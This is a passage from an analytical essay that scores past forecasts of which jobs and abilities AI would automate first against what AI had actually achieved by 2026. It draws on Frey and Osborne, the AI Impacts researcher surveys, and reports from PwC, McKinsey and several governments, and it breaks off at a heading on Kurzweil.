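In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, published ten years after the original paper, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated what machines would soon do. They conceded that machines could now handle many social tasks that take place online, and creative tasks that consist of recombining existing ideas. Their new rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, machines can potentially do it. Travel agents were now among the workers they expected to disappear, although the 2013 paper had put their probability of automation at only 0.099.

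Frey and Osborne later gave their earlier work a little too much credit. In 2013 they had cited the store of knowledge needed for a subtle joke as a reason to expect difficulty. In 2023 they recalled having noted that "all that was needed, in principle" was a large database of jokes and a way to measure performance, which makes the task sound more achievable than they had suggested.

In the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also made new forecasts: they expected machines to take over the jobs of telemarketers, call center operators, copy editors and forklift drivers. The Chicago figures are consistent with this for telemarketers and proofreaders but not, so far, for forklift drivers. However, much of the change for telemarketers and proofreaders happened before Frey and Osborne made these forecasts.

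They also predicted that ChatGPT would not replace journalists and that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, would not replace coders. They expected these tools to help beginners most and expose experienced workers to more competition. They compared this to the arrival of Uber. Satellite navigation had made knowing the streets worthless, so many more people could drive a taxi, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent in cities that Uber entered. Early experiments supported them. Programmers with Copilot finished a task 56 percent faster, and the least experienced gained the most. In customer service, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent, and novices again gained the most.

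If AI had opened these occupations to beginners as Uber opened taxi driving, employment of young workers in them should have held up well, but payroll data show that it has fallen behind. One explanation is that a tool that makes a novice more productive can also let an experienced colleague do without the novice. Frey and Osborne could still be right about newcomers who switch into creative work later in life, since age is an imperfect measure of experience. They were also right that coders and journalists would still exist, but their forecast of who would benefit looks wrong.

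Their forecast about the technology was less accurate. Frey and Osborne thought the limit of what language models could do "may not be too far from current models", meaning GPT-4. They doubted that developers could find much more text to train on, or that companies would spend much more on computing. Spending has since risen sharply. Broady and colleagues cite $5.3 billion in orders for AI infrastructure at Cisco alone between January and mid-May 2026. They also report that most developers at Spotify now review code that AI has written instead of writing it themselves.

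On physical work, Frey and Osborne largely kept their 2013 view that jobs requiring complex perception and manipulation were relatively safe. They expected machines to keep advancing mainly where engineers can simplify the surroundings, as in warehouses. They expected driving on public roads to remain difficult because a mistake can kill someone. That is a change of emphasis from 2013, when they gave taxi drivers a 0.89 probability of automation, and it brings them closer to the order Simon predicted in 1960.

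Frey and Osborne also gave a reason to distrust any exposure score that adds up the tasks a machine can do. A task-by-task assessment would have found the lamplighter's job safe, since nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts, but electric lamps removed the need for those tasks. At first each lamp had its own switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Later a substation controlled all the lamps. Frey and Osborne thought that generative AI was still at the single-switch stage, because a person had to write each prompt and choose among the results, and that its "substation moment" would require new breakthroughs.

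Frey and Osborne's reappraisal is hard to score because they expected the bottlenecks of 2013 to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs" but did not define a breakthrough. Developers have since changed how they train models as well as how large they make them, so people can disagree about whether the forecast failed or its condition no longer holds.

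## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Frey and Osborne's earlier forecast is hard to score because they ranked whole occupations and declined to give dates.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of a survey that Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, ran with three colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, 352 of them replied. A quarter of the survey's 32 milestones concern games.

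Respondents estimated when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if the lab chose to.

Each researcher answered questions about four randomly chosen milestones, so each milestone received only 24 to 52 answers. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first two columns of figures below show the median answers to these two questions, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The last column shows the combined estimate that Grace and colleagues published.

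| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Published estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 6 | 40% | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% | 9.6 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 7 | 50% | 8 |
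| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% | 8.2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 10 | 57.5% | 8.4 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km, on two legs | 10 | 30% | 11.8 |
| Compose a top-forty song | 10 | 27.5% | 11.4 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% | 33.8 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 5% | 43.4 |

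### Why the published dates differ

Some researchers had to name the year by which AI would have a given chance of being able to do a task, and others had to give the chance that it could do the task by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but asking for probabilities usually produced later dates. Researchers who named a year expected an even chance of AI writing a good high-school essay within seven years, while those who gave a probability put it at only 25 percent within ten.

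Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which wording gave better forecasts, so they combined them. They fitted a smooth curve *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) to each person's three answers, giving the probability that the milestone would arrive within *t* years, and then averaged the curves of everyone who had answered:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)

The published estimate is the *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches one half. For the essay this is 9.6 years, later than the seven years in the first column because of the pessimistic answers to the other question. The average of many curves can also reach one half earlier or later than the typical person's curve, which is why the published estimate for simple Python code is 8.2 years although the median answer under both wordings was ten.

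Some accounts date the bestseller milestone to 2049 and others to 2059. The published estimate is 33 years, and counting from 2016 again gives 2049, the date in the paper's abstract. The year 2059 fits the theorem milestone, which was estimated at 43.4 years. Scott Alexander's date of 2046, in the essay discussed below, is also legitimate because it uses only the people who named a year.

### The order that researchers expected

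Researchers agreed with only part of the popular order. They expected a machine to fold laundry long before it wrote a bestselling novel, and they thought truck driving would be fully automatable by about 2027. But they didn't expect physical tasks as a group to come first. Those who named a year gave the same estimate, ten years, for assembling LEGO, running a race, writing simple code and composing a hit song. Researchers expected machines to master several games first and research mathematics last, after writing a bestseller.

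The date for truck driving comes from a separate set of questions about occupations, so comparing it with the dates for the essay or the laundry is risky. Researchers gave much later dates for jobs than for tasks. They expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years but to be able to take over every occupation only in 122 years, though the two should mean nearly the same thing. AI Impacts warns about this, noting that a mathematician's whole job would presumably take longer to automate than the narrow task of proving theorems.

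### The score in 2023

Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the 32 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" allowed a lab one year to build the system, so he counted only what researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that AI had publicly reached 10 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities added up to an expected total of about 9.

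That is a good result for the overall pace. To test the individual forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability *p* of each event and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)²

The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The score got worse when Levermore made all their dates 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner. It also got worse, rising to 0.31, when he randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, so that the laundry milestone, for example, might get the date for poker. He took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which parts of AI would advance fastest.

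The evidence is weaker than the two scores suggest, because 0.31 came from a single shuffle. Levermore rounded every forecast to 10, 50 or 90 percent, so the scores of other shuffles are easy to calculate. The average over all shuffles is 0.27, and about one in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Someone who gave every milestone a probability of 31 percent, the share of milestones AI had reached, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, but the comparison shows how little the researchers' score depended on getting the order right.

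The errors were not spread evenly. Under Levermore's rounding, 24 milestones had a probability of 10 percent, and AI reached six of these anyway:

- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no agreed answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game
- making a video of a scene from a new angle

These six account for about 70 percent of the total penalty, and all but the video milestone involve language or code. Of the seven milestones at 50 percent, AI missed four: folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. Levermore concluded that text and coding had moved faster than researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

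The failures at games may partly reflect a lack of interest. The survey was about what a lab *could* do, but Levermore could only count what labs had done and announced, and after 2020 well-funded labs had more useful work for their engineers than games like Angry Birds. Several games also had demanding conditions. The StarCraft program had to play from a video of the screen, and beating people at Go counted only if the program had trained on no more games than a human champion plays.

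Alexander graded the list again later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and found that 11 milestones had been reached. The additional one was the high-school essay, which he dated to 2023, the year the researchers had predicted. He called their accuracy "mind-boggling". That was defensible for the dates, since the researchers had been too early about as often as too late, but their largest errors had not yet appeared.

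### Mathematics

In 2016, researchers who named a year expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2051 and to produce publishable theorems routinely in 2066. AI did the first in 2025 and the second, on a reasonable reading, in 2026. The forecasts for the other milestones AI has reached were off by no more than about five years.

The Putnam is a yearly 12-problem exam for university students in North America. For the exam of December 6, 2025, an official proctor gave the problems to the startup Axiom as each part began, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Axiom's system, AxiomProver, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It solved 8 of the problems within the exam time and the other 4 over the following days. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the first problem took 110 minutes and its proof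 ran to 652 lines, while the third took 165 minutes and 1,333 lines.

The milestone does not mention a time limit, but a strict judge could object that the best students work under one and that AxiomProver finished a third of the paper late. Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, suggest that requiring a time limit would delay the date by only months. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 points out of 42 there. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Two Chinese companies reported perfect scores that month, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Whether the milestone is dated to 2025 or 2026, it came at least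 25 years before the forecast of 2051.

The theorem milestone was much harder than the Putnam because competition problems have known solutions, yet AI reached it within a year of the Putnam result. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reported that journals had accepted work containing AxiomProver's proofs. In June, Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* described a test of ten research-level problems, of which the best model got six or seven right.

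In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that begins smoothly can ever develop infinite speeds. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up a method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-generated solutions, according to Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math*.

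There are enough papers to meet the milestone's requirement that the system prove theorems "routinely". The requirement that it also come up with the theorems is less clearly met, because the best-known results answer questions that people had already asked. But the survey's test was whether a leading lab could build such a system within a year, and after 722 papers it is hard to argue that OpenAI could not. Even if it needed another year or two, the forecast of 2066 would be badly wrong.

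### Forecast order and actual order

The table below groups all 32 milestones by the median answer of the researchers who named a year. Alexander graded everything up to 2023, and the two mathematics results come from the reports above.

| Forecast in 2016 (years) | Reached | Not reached by 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Poker (2019) | | Alexander |
| 4 | | Angry Birds | Alexander |
| 4.5 | Grouping images of unfamiliar objects (2021) | | Alexander |
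| 5 | Learning to sort long lists (2022); simple factual questions (2022) | StarCraft; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | Alexander |
| 5.5 | | Folding laundry | Alexander |
| 6 | | Telephone banking | Alexander |
| 7 | High-school essay (2023) | Translation | Alexander |
| 8 | | Recognizing an object after one picture | Alexander |
| 8.5 | | Go with a human amount of practice | Alexander |
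| 10 | Python code (2021); video from a new angle (2021); transcription (2022); open-ended questions (2022); questions without agreed answers (2022); explaining game moves (2022) | Learning a language from subtitled films; reading aloud like an actor; any new computer game; all Atari games; 5 km race; LEGO; top-forty song; song in a given artist's style; finding the physical laws of a virtual world | Alexander |
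| 20 | | Deciphering a newly found language | Alexander |
| 30 | | Bestselling fiction | Alexander |
| 35 | Putnam competition (2025) | | Axiom |
| 50 | Publishable theorems (2026) | | Live Science; Palazzolo |

The verdicts in the third column date from 2023. AI has almost certainly reached some of these milestones since then, including translation and reading aloud, but it is hard to say in which year it reached each one.

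The first step in computing the rank correlation between the two orders is to rank the forecasts from 1 to 32, with tied milestones sharing their average rank. Poker is 1, laundry is 8, and the fifteen milestones at ten years occupy places 14 to 28, so each gets 21. The second step is to rank the milestones by when AI reached them. As of 2023, poker is again 1, the three from 2021 get 3 each, the six from 2022 get 7.5, and the essay is 11. The 21 that AI had not reached must come later than all of these, in an unknown order, so they share the last places and get 22 each. The final step is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, *a* and *b*, each of which averages 16.5:

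ρ = Σ(*a* − 16.5)(*b* − 16.5) / √[Σ(*a* − 16.5)² Σ(*b* − 16.5)²] = 535 / √(2442.5 × 1938.5) ≈ 0.25

This agreement is weak. The correlation between two unrelated orderings of 32 items would be above 0.35 or below -0.35 about one time in twenty, so a correlation of 0.25 could easily be due to chance.

Updating the correlation to December 2026 requires an assumption about the 19 undated milestones. If AI reached none of them before the two in mathematics, the Putnam moves up to place 12 and the theorems to 13, and the correlation falls to 0.11. If AI reached all 19 before the Putnam, mathematics did come last, and the correlation rises to 0.36. That is hard to believe, because laundry, LEGO, Angry Birds and the bestseller would all have had to come before December 2025. A more plausible assumption is that the language, speech and music milestones came before the Putnam and the rest of the 19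 come after the theorems, which also gives 0.11.

The researchers were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach in the first few years, but much less accurate about which ones. They placed school essays more accurately than the popular order did, expecting them fairly soon. Their worst mistakes were at the ends of the list, where they put games and laundry too early and mathematics far too late.

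### How the later surveys moved the milestones

Three later surveys show whether researchers noticed. The first, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in 2019, is of little use for this comparison because it reworded or altered many of the 2016 questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2016 survey had already shown that wording could change the answers substantially.

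AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey almost unchanged in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents. Alexander compared the two sets of dates and found that, over those six years, the typical milestone had moved three years further into the future. Researchers in both years seemed to treat moderately hard tasks as five to ten years away. Alexander suggests that many of them chose a number that sounded reasonable, and that the 2016 panel looked prescient partly because the numbers that sounded reasonable that year turned out to be right.

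The 2022 panel made poor forecasts even for tasks that AI had already done. It expected a program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though the program Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it had reached five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

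However, they moved the expected dates for the hardest milestones much closer. The Putnam went from 2051 to 2027, the theorems from 2066 to 2037, and the bestseller from 2046 to 2032. The revised date for the Putnam was off by only about two years.

The order of the forecasts changed less than these examples suggest. By the same method as above, the rank correlation between the 2016 and 2022 dates is 0.62, so the two forecast orders were much closer to each other than either was to the order in which the capabilities arrived. Alexander puts the correlation between the 2022 forecasts and what AI had done by 2023 at 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the calculation. The method used here gives 0.31 for the 2022 forecasts and 0.25 for the 2016 forecasts. Either way, researchers had not clearly become better at predicting the order after six more years.

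The October 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, and took place about a year after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results. Researchers gave earlier dates than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 milestones and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares the dates for 18 of the milestones with those given in 2016. Researchers still gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of them.

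This time the order also changed, and its correlation with the 2016 order is 0.49, though a little of the difference is because the 2023 order combines both wordings of the question. Simple Python code moved to first place and the high-school essay to second. Laundry fell from 8th to 22nd, and the bestseller rose from 30th to 24th. Researchers had seen language models write and changed their minds about writing and code. They had also become less hopeful about robots.

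Researchers did not extend the lesson to mathematics. Of the original 32 milestones, proving publishable theorems was still expected last, in 22 years. The 2023 survey also added some new milestones. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help, and 17 years to produce a robot that could install the electrical wiring in a new house. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey.

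Some of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 responses. Jobs in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media got 39.

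## The order in consultancy and government reports

Officials and employers probably saw forecasts of automation more often in reports by consultancies and public bodies than in surveys of researchers. Seven prominent reports of this kind from 2016 to 2021 give a fair picture of what these institutions expected. They come from PwC, McKinsey, Stanford University, the White House, the World Economic Forum, the US National Intelligence Council and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. The seven are not a random sample, so counting them can show that an assumption was common but not exactly how common.

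### PwC's three waves

The most complete timetable is in *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, which the accounting and consulting firm PwC released in February 2018. It estimates how many existing jobs in 29 countries would be at high risk of automation, meaning a probability of at least 70 percent, and divides the years to the mid-2030s into three overlapping waves. The shares below come from PwC's press release, *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust to future waves* (2018).

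| Wave | Mature by | Jobs at high risk (cumulative) | What machines take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Early 2020s | 3% | Calculations, simple internet searches, analysis of structured data such as credit scoring |
| Augmentation | Late 2020s | 19% | Filling in forms, exchanging information, moving objects in warehouses; partly self-driving vehicles |
| Autonomy | Mid-2030s | 30% | Physical labor, work with the hands, solving problems in changing surroundings; driverless vehicles at scale |

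PwC expected automation to affect clerical work most in the 2020s, before physical work. It estimated that the share of clerical jobs at high risk would rise from 10 percent in the algorithm wave to 49 percent by the end of the augmentation wave and 54 percent by the end of the autonomy wave. Because women hold more of the clerical jobs and men more of the driving and building jobs, PwC expected automation to affect women more until the late 2020s and men more after that.

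The algorithm wave was easy to forecast because firms were already using software to analyze structured data, and PwC itself described the wave as well underway. But the forecast left out language models' ability to write articles and working code, which they also had by the early 2020s.

The augmentation wave still has a few years left, but PwC looks broadly right about form-filling and exchanging information, which language models now do well. PwC also expected "a decreased need for many programming languages" during this wave, as software took over repeatable programming tasks and machines began to build and redesign learning algorithms. That was a good forecast for 2018, and it placed the change in the right decade.

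However, the remark had no visible effect on PwC's estimates for occupations, which put professionals' risk of automation at only around 10 percent even in the mid-2030s. The international classification of occupations counts software developers, authors, journalists and graphic designers as professionals.

So far, PwC has also been right to put physical autonomy last. Driverless taxis work in some cities, but neither driverless vehicles nor robots that can do a builder's job have spread through the economy. PwC's date for this stage, the mid-2030s, is still years away, so only the order can be checked yet.

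PwC's risk estimates were mainly about technical feasibility, but it dated each wave by when the technology would mature across the whole economy, which is closer to deployment. It would be unfair to date writing by its first good demonstration and driving by its spread through the economy, but writing came first on either measure. *What's the future of generative AI?*, a 2023 collection of McKinsey charts, reported that the vast majority of workers surveyed had tried generative AI tools at least once. That doesn't show regular use, but very few workers had even ridden in a driverless car by then.

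None of the three waves includes writing or design. PwC sorted work into six kinds of task and put writing under "literacy skills", which it treated as protection against automation. Professionals spent 7 percent of their time on literacy tasks, nearly twice the average, while machine operators spent 2 percent. PwC gave the professionals' higher share as one reason for their low risk. Design appears in a footnote, as a skill workers might usefully learn. Elsewhere, PwC listed customer service chatbots and digital mock-ups of products among business uses of AI, but gave no dates for them.

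PwC's projections ran to 2037. If it expected machines to do creative work at all, it presumably expected this after 2037, so its forecast would be off by at least 15 years.

### Why a high risk is not an early date

PwC's figures also show why it is risky to infer an order from a list of percentages. PwC expected finance to be the most exposed sector in the algorithm wave, at 8 percent, with transport well behind. By the mid-2030s, it expected transport to have the largest share of jobs at high risk, at 52 percent, compared with just over 30 percent in finance. The later figures alone would suggest that PwC expected machines to drive trucks before they did the work of a bank. Similarly, PwC expected machine operators and assemblers to end up with the highest risk of any occupation, at 64 percent, although clerks would be ahead of them for most of the 2020s.

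The percentage of a job that machines will eventually be able to do does not determine when they will be able to do it, because even a fully automatable job may need technology that is far off. PwC started with Frey and Osborne's judgments, added dates, and moved drivers from near the front of the pair's rough timeline to the back.

It is less clear how PwC arrived at the dates. According to its technical annex, PwC varied its estimates of automation across a range of scenarios and used a model of AI's effects on the whole economy to spread the results over the years from 2018 to 2037. This does not explain why driving should mature a decade after form-filling. The economists may have based the late date for driving more on their own sense of the technology than on the model. PwC warned that the results were only a broad indication.

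### McKinsey's dates for creativity and language

McKinsey's *A Future That Works* (2017) divided work into about 2,000 activities and estimated the share of time spent on them that existing technology could automate. Physical work in predictable surroundings, such as packing or welding on a line, ranked highest at 81 percent, followed by processing data at 69 percent and collecting data at 64 percent. The shares were much lower for physical work in unpredictable surroundings (26 percent), dealing with customers and other outsiders (20 percent), applying expertise (18 percent), and managing people (9 percent).

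McKinsey distinguished between kinds of physical work, much as Herbert Simon had distinguished between simplified and messy surroundings in 1960. It rated a gardener's work as almost as hard to automate as an expert's. Its ranking of what machines could do in 2017 was reasonable, but it made mistakes in estimating what would come next.

McKinsey also estimated when technology would match the typical person at various abilities, and in 2023 it published new estimates beside the old ones. The years are approximate.

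| Ability | Estimate in 2017 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 |
| Sensing emotions and social cues | 2037 | 2030 |
| Logical reasoning and problem-solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Coordinating with several others | 2045 | 2035 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Expressing emotions appropriately | 2048 | 2031 |
| Reasoning about emotions and social situations | 2050 | 2033 |
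| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 |

McKinsey's 2017 forecast put understanding language last, which is consistent with the view that it requires general intelligence. In 2023, McKinsey moved its date for understanding language 30 years earlier and its date for creativity 25 years earlier, but it moved its dates for social abilities only 7 to 17 years earlier. It did not change its date for generating language, which it had always treated as a separate and easier ability. That separation was sensible, but it does not seem to have made McKinsey more optimistic about creative work.

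The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated as for the survey milestones above, is 0.39. Most of that comes from the first row, which was at the top both times. Without it, the correlation is 0.08, so McKinsey's new order for the other seven abilities was almost unrelated to its old one. The new column's dates for social abilities were still forecasts when McKinsey published it, so it doesn't record the order in which the abilities actually arrived. The chart also leaves out dexterity and movement, so it cannot show whether McKinsey had expected capable robots before creative software.

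When McKinsey revised its estimates to allow for generative AI, the share of work it considered automatable rose by 39 percentage points for educators, 29 for scientists, engineers and other technical professionals, and 25 for people in creative work and arts management. The share rose by only 7 points for transport and 4 for builders. A large rise partly reflects a low starting point, but the changes do show where McKinsey thought it had been most wrong.

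#### The claim that McKinsey exempted the arts

People sometimes cite McKinsey as having said that the arts were safe from automation. One source of this claim is O'Marah (2018), a column on the website of the research firm Gartner. Citing a McKinsey chart, O'Marah wrote that McKinsey judged jobs in arts, design, entertainment and media to be "essentially beyond automation". He therefore advised supply chain managers to automate data collection and other repetitive tasks, and to leave creative and personal work to people.

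*A Future That Works* gave arts, entertainment and recreation an automation potential of 41 percent, but this does not show that McKinsey foresaw machines making art. The figure covers the whole sector, including the people who sell tickets, mow golf courses and run amusement parks. Much of their work is routine, so the figure reveals little about painters or screenwriters. Still, O'Marah's summary is too strong for a sector in which McKinsey thought machines could do two-fifths of the work. The dates in the table are better evidence of McKinsey's view. They show that it expected creativity to arrive late, around 2048, rather than never.

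### Driving as the example of what came next

Three of the reports used driving as a leading example of what AI would soon do. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), a panel of academics and people from industry, tried to foresee in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* how AI would affect a typical North American city over the following 15 years. Their report was the first from a Stanford project that plans to publish at regular intervals for a century. They expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon, but were much more cautious about other robots. They thought the cost and difficulty of building reliable machines would limit robots in homes and offices to narrow jobs such as cleaning and deliveries.

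The panel was too hopeful about cars, but its caution about household robots has held up well. It also had little reason to rank either against writing or programming. AI100's *2016 Report* (2016), a summary of the study, lists the eight areas the panel chose: transportation, service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment, and entertainment. Two of these involve machines that move around, and none is about writing or software. The list is only weak evidence of where the panel expected large changes, because the panel was asking about life in a city, and software development is not an obvious part of that.

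Three months later, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016). President Obama's economic advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. They also sorted occupations by pay and used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to estimate that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. A post on a law firm's blog, Inside Privacy's *White House Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, summarized the message that the threatened jobs were highly concentrated among lower-paid workers.

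The White House ranking orders jobs by wage, so it is at most an indirect forecast of capability. It is also doubtful as a forecast of deployment, because if two jobs are equally easy to automate, a firm saves more by automating the higher-paid one. The ranking therefore depends entirely on the assumption that low-paid work is easier for machines, which was itself in dispute.

The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the American government, published *Global Trends 2040* in March 2021. The report gave driving a car and diagnosing a disease as its two examples of tasks that had once seemed to need a person, but that machines already did or might do within a decade. Diagnosis is skilled mental work, so the council did not put all physical work before mental work. The report did not include writing as an example, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language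 model that could already produce passable articles, nine months earlier.

### Clerks, factory workers and the less educated

For *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 300 large companies how they expected their workforces to change by 2022. The companies expected to need fewer data-entry clerks, bookkeepers, secretaries, factory workers and drivers, and more software developers. They listed creativity and originality among the skills that would become more important. They also expected machines to do 62 percent of the work of processing and finding information by 2022, up from 46 percent in 2018.

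This is mainly a forecast of employment, and it covers only four years. AI's later ability to program should not count against it, since an employer can correctly expect to hire more developers in 2022 without having an opinion about what software will be able to do in 2026. The forecast does show that employers planned around a division in which machines handled records and repetitive production while people did the creative and technical work.

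*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), an OECD working paper by the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, so two people with the same job title can face different risks. It therefore used a survey in which workers described what they did at work. Risk was higher for people who spent much of their time exchanging information, selling, or using their hands, and lower for those whose jobs required long education, cooperation with colleagues, or influencing others. As in PwC's report, the jobs at risk were a mix of manual and clerical work, and the most educated workers were the safest.

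### The count

The expected order failed most clearly for the illustrator and the truck driver, so the last column of the table shows whether each report predicted that AI would do driving or similar physical work before writing, programming or creative work.

| Report | Early | Late | How it gives the order | Physical before creative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues, 2016 | Self-driving vehicles | Versatile robots in homes and offices | Stated for vehicles and robots only | No comparison |
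| OECD, 2016 | Exchanging information, selling, work with the hands | Work that needs long education or influencing people | Implied by risk | Yes |
| Executive Office of the President, 2016 | Low-paid jobs, driving | Well-paid jobs | Implied by risk | Yes |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Predictable physical work, handling data | Creativity, social abilities, understanding language | Dates for abilities, percentages for activities | Partly |
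| PwC, 2018 | Calculation, then clerical work | Driving and construction; creative work has no date | Stated, with dates | Yes |
| World Economic Forum, 2018 | Clerks, factory workers, drivers | Software development, creative skills | Implied by expected hiring | Yes |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Driving, medical diagnosis | Not stated | Examples only | No comparison |

Four of the seven reports put physical work ahead of creative work, mostly by implication. McKinsey did so only for predictable physical work, and the other two did not compare them. None of the seven put writing, programming or art ahead of driving, although all three came first.

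Sam Altman's full version of the expected order, from physical work through mental work to creativity, is much harder to find in these reports. Only McKinsey comes near it, and only because it rated predictable physical work somewhat more automatable than handling data. PwC put office work clearly ahead of driving, and the OECD and the World Economic Forum put a mix of clerical and manual jobs first. These institutions expected creative and highly educated work to come late, but they did not generally expect physical work to come first.

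The reports that expected clerical work to come early were right. PwC got more of the order right than the others because it also put driving after clerical work. Its main error was about professionals, and every other report that took a position on them made a similar error.

### One set of estimates in several reports

The four or five institutions agreed, but their reports were not independent. Three of the four clear cases drew on Frey and Osborne's estimates from 2013. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what informed people believed than it looks, and it was weaker evidence about the future than it must have seemed to a reader in 2018.

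The OECD economists started from Frey and Osborne's results and worked out which tasks went with a high or low risk. The White House used the same results directly and also drew on the OECD paper. The Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne ran a program on technology and employment, announced the White House citation on its website. PwC took its initial labels from Frey and Osborne and its method from the OECD. If Frey and Osborne were wrong about creative work, all three reports would be wrong about it in the same direction.

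McKinsey made its own ratings of what machines could do, and the World Economic Forum surveyed employers, so neither depended on those estimates. The five reports that took a position therefore contain about three separate judgments, and even these are not fully separate, since employers who answered the Forum's 2018 survey could have read any of the earlier reports. This overlap weakens the agreement more as evidence of what machines could do than as evidence of what people believed. An institution that borrows an estimate has still chosen to believe it, and nobody at the White House or PwC seems to have found the low risk for creative work strange enough to reject.

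In the best-known dispute of the period, Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of jobs at high risk of automation, while the OECD economists put only around 10 percent at high risk. People argued for years about which estimate was right, but both came from the same judgments about which occupations machines could do. The argument was therefore about how to count jobs, and it could not test the order in which capabilities were expected to arrive.

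PwC sampled more than 200,000 workers and wrote that the larger sample gave "increased confidence" in its estimates of how risk varied between industries and workers. A larger sample gives a more accurate picture of what people do at work but no information about what machines can do, and PwC still relied on Frey and Osborne's labels for that.

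## The order in narrative scenarios

Narrative scenarios describe the future as a sequence of events, so they give an order, which a list of probabilities can leave vague. This makes them a useful check on how widely people shared the institutions' assumption. Six people published well-known scenarios or timetables between 1998 and 2021: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Max Tegmark, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, Sam Altman, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

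The order in which capabilities arrive matters more here than the dates, because a scenario can get every date wrong and still get the order right. The most useful comparison is between work done with language or on a screen and physical work in surroundings that haven't been simplified, such as driving and housework.

### Kurzweil's 2009 and 2019

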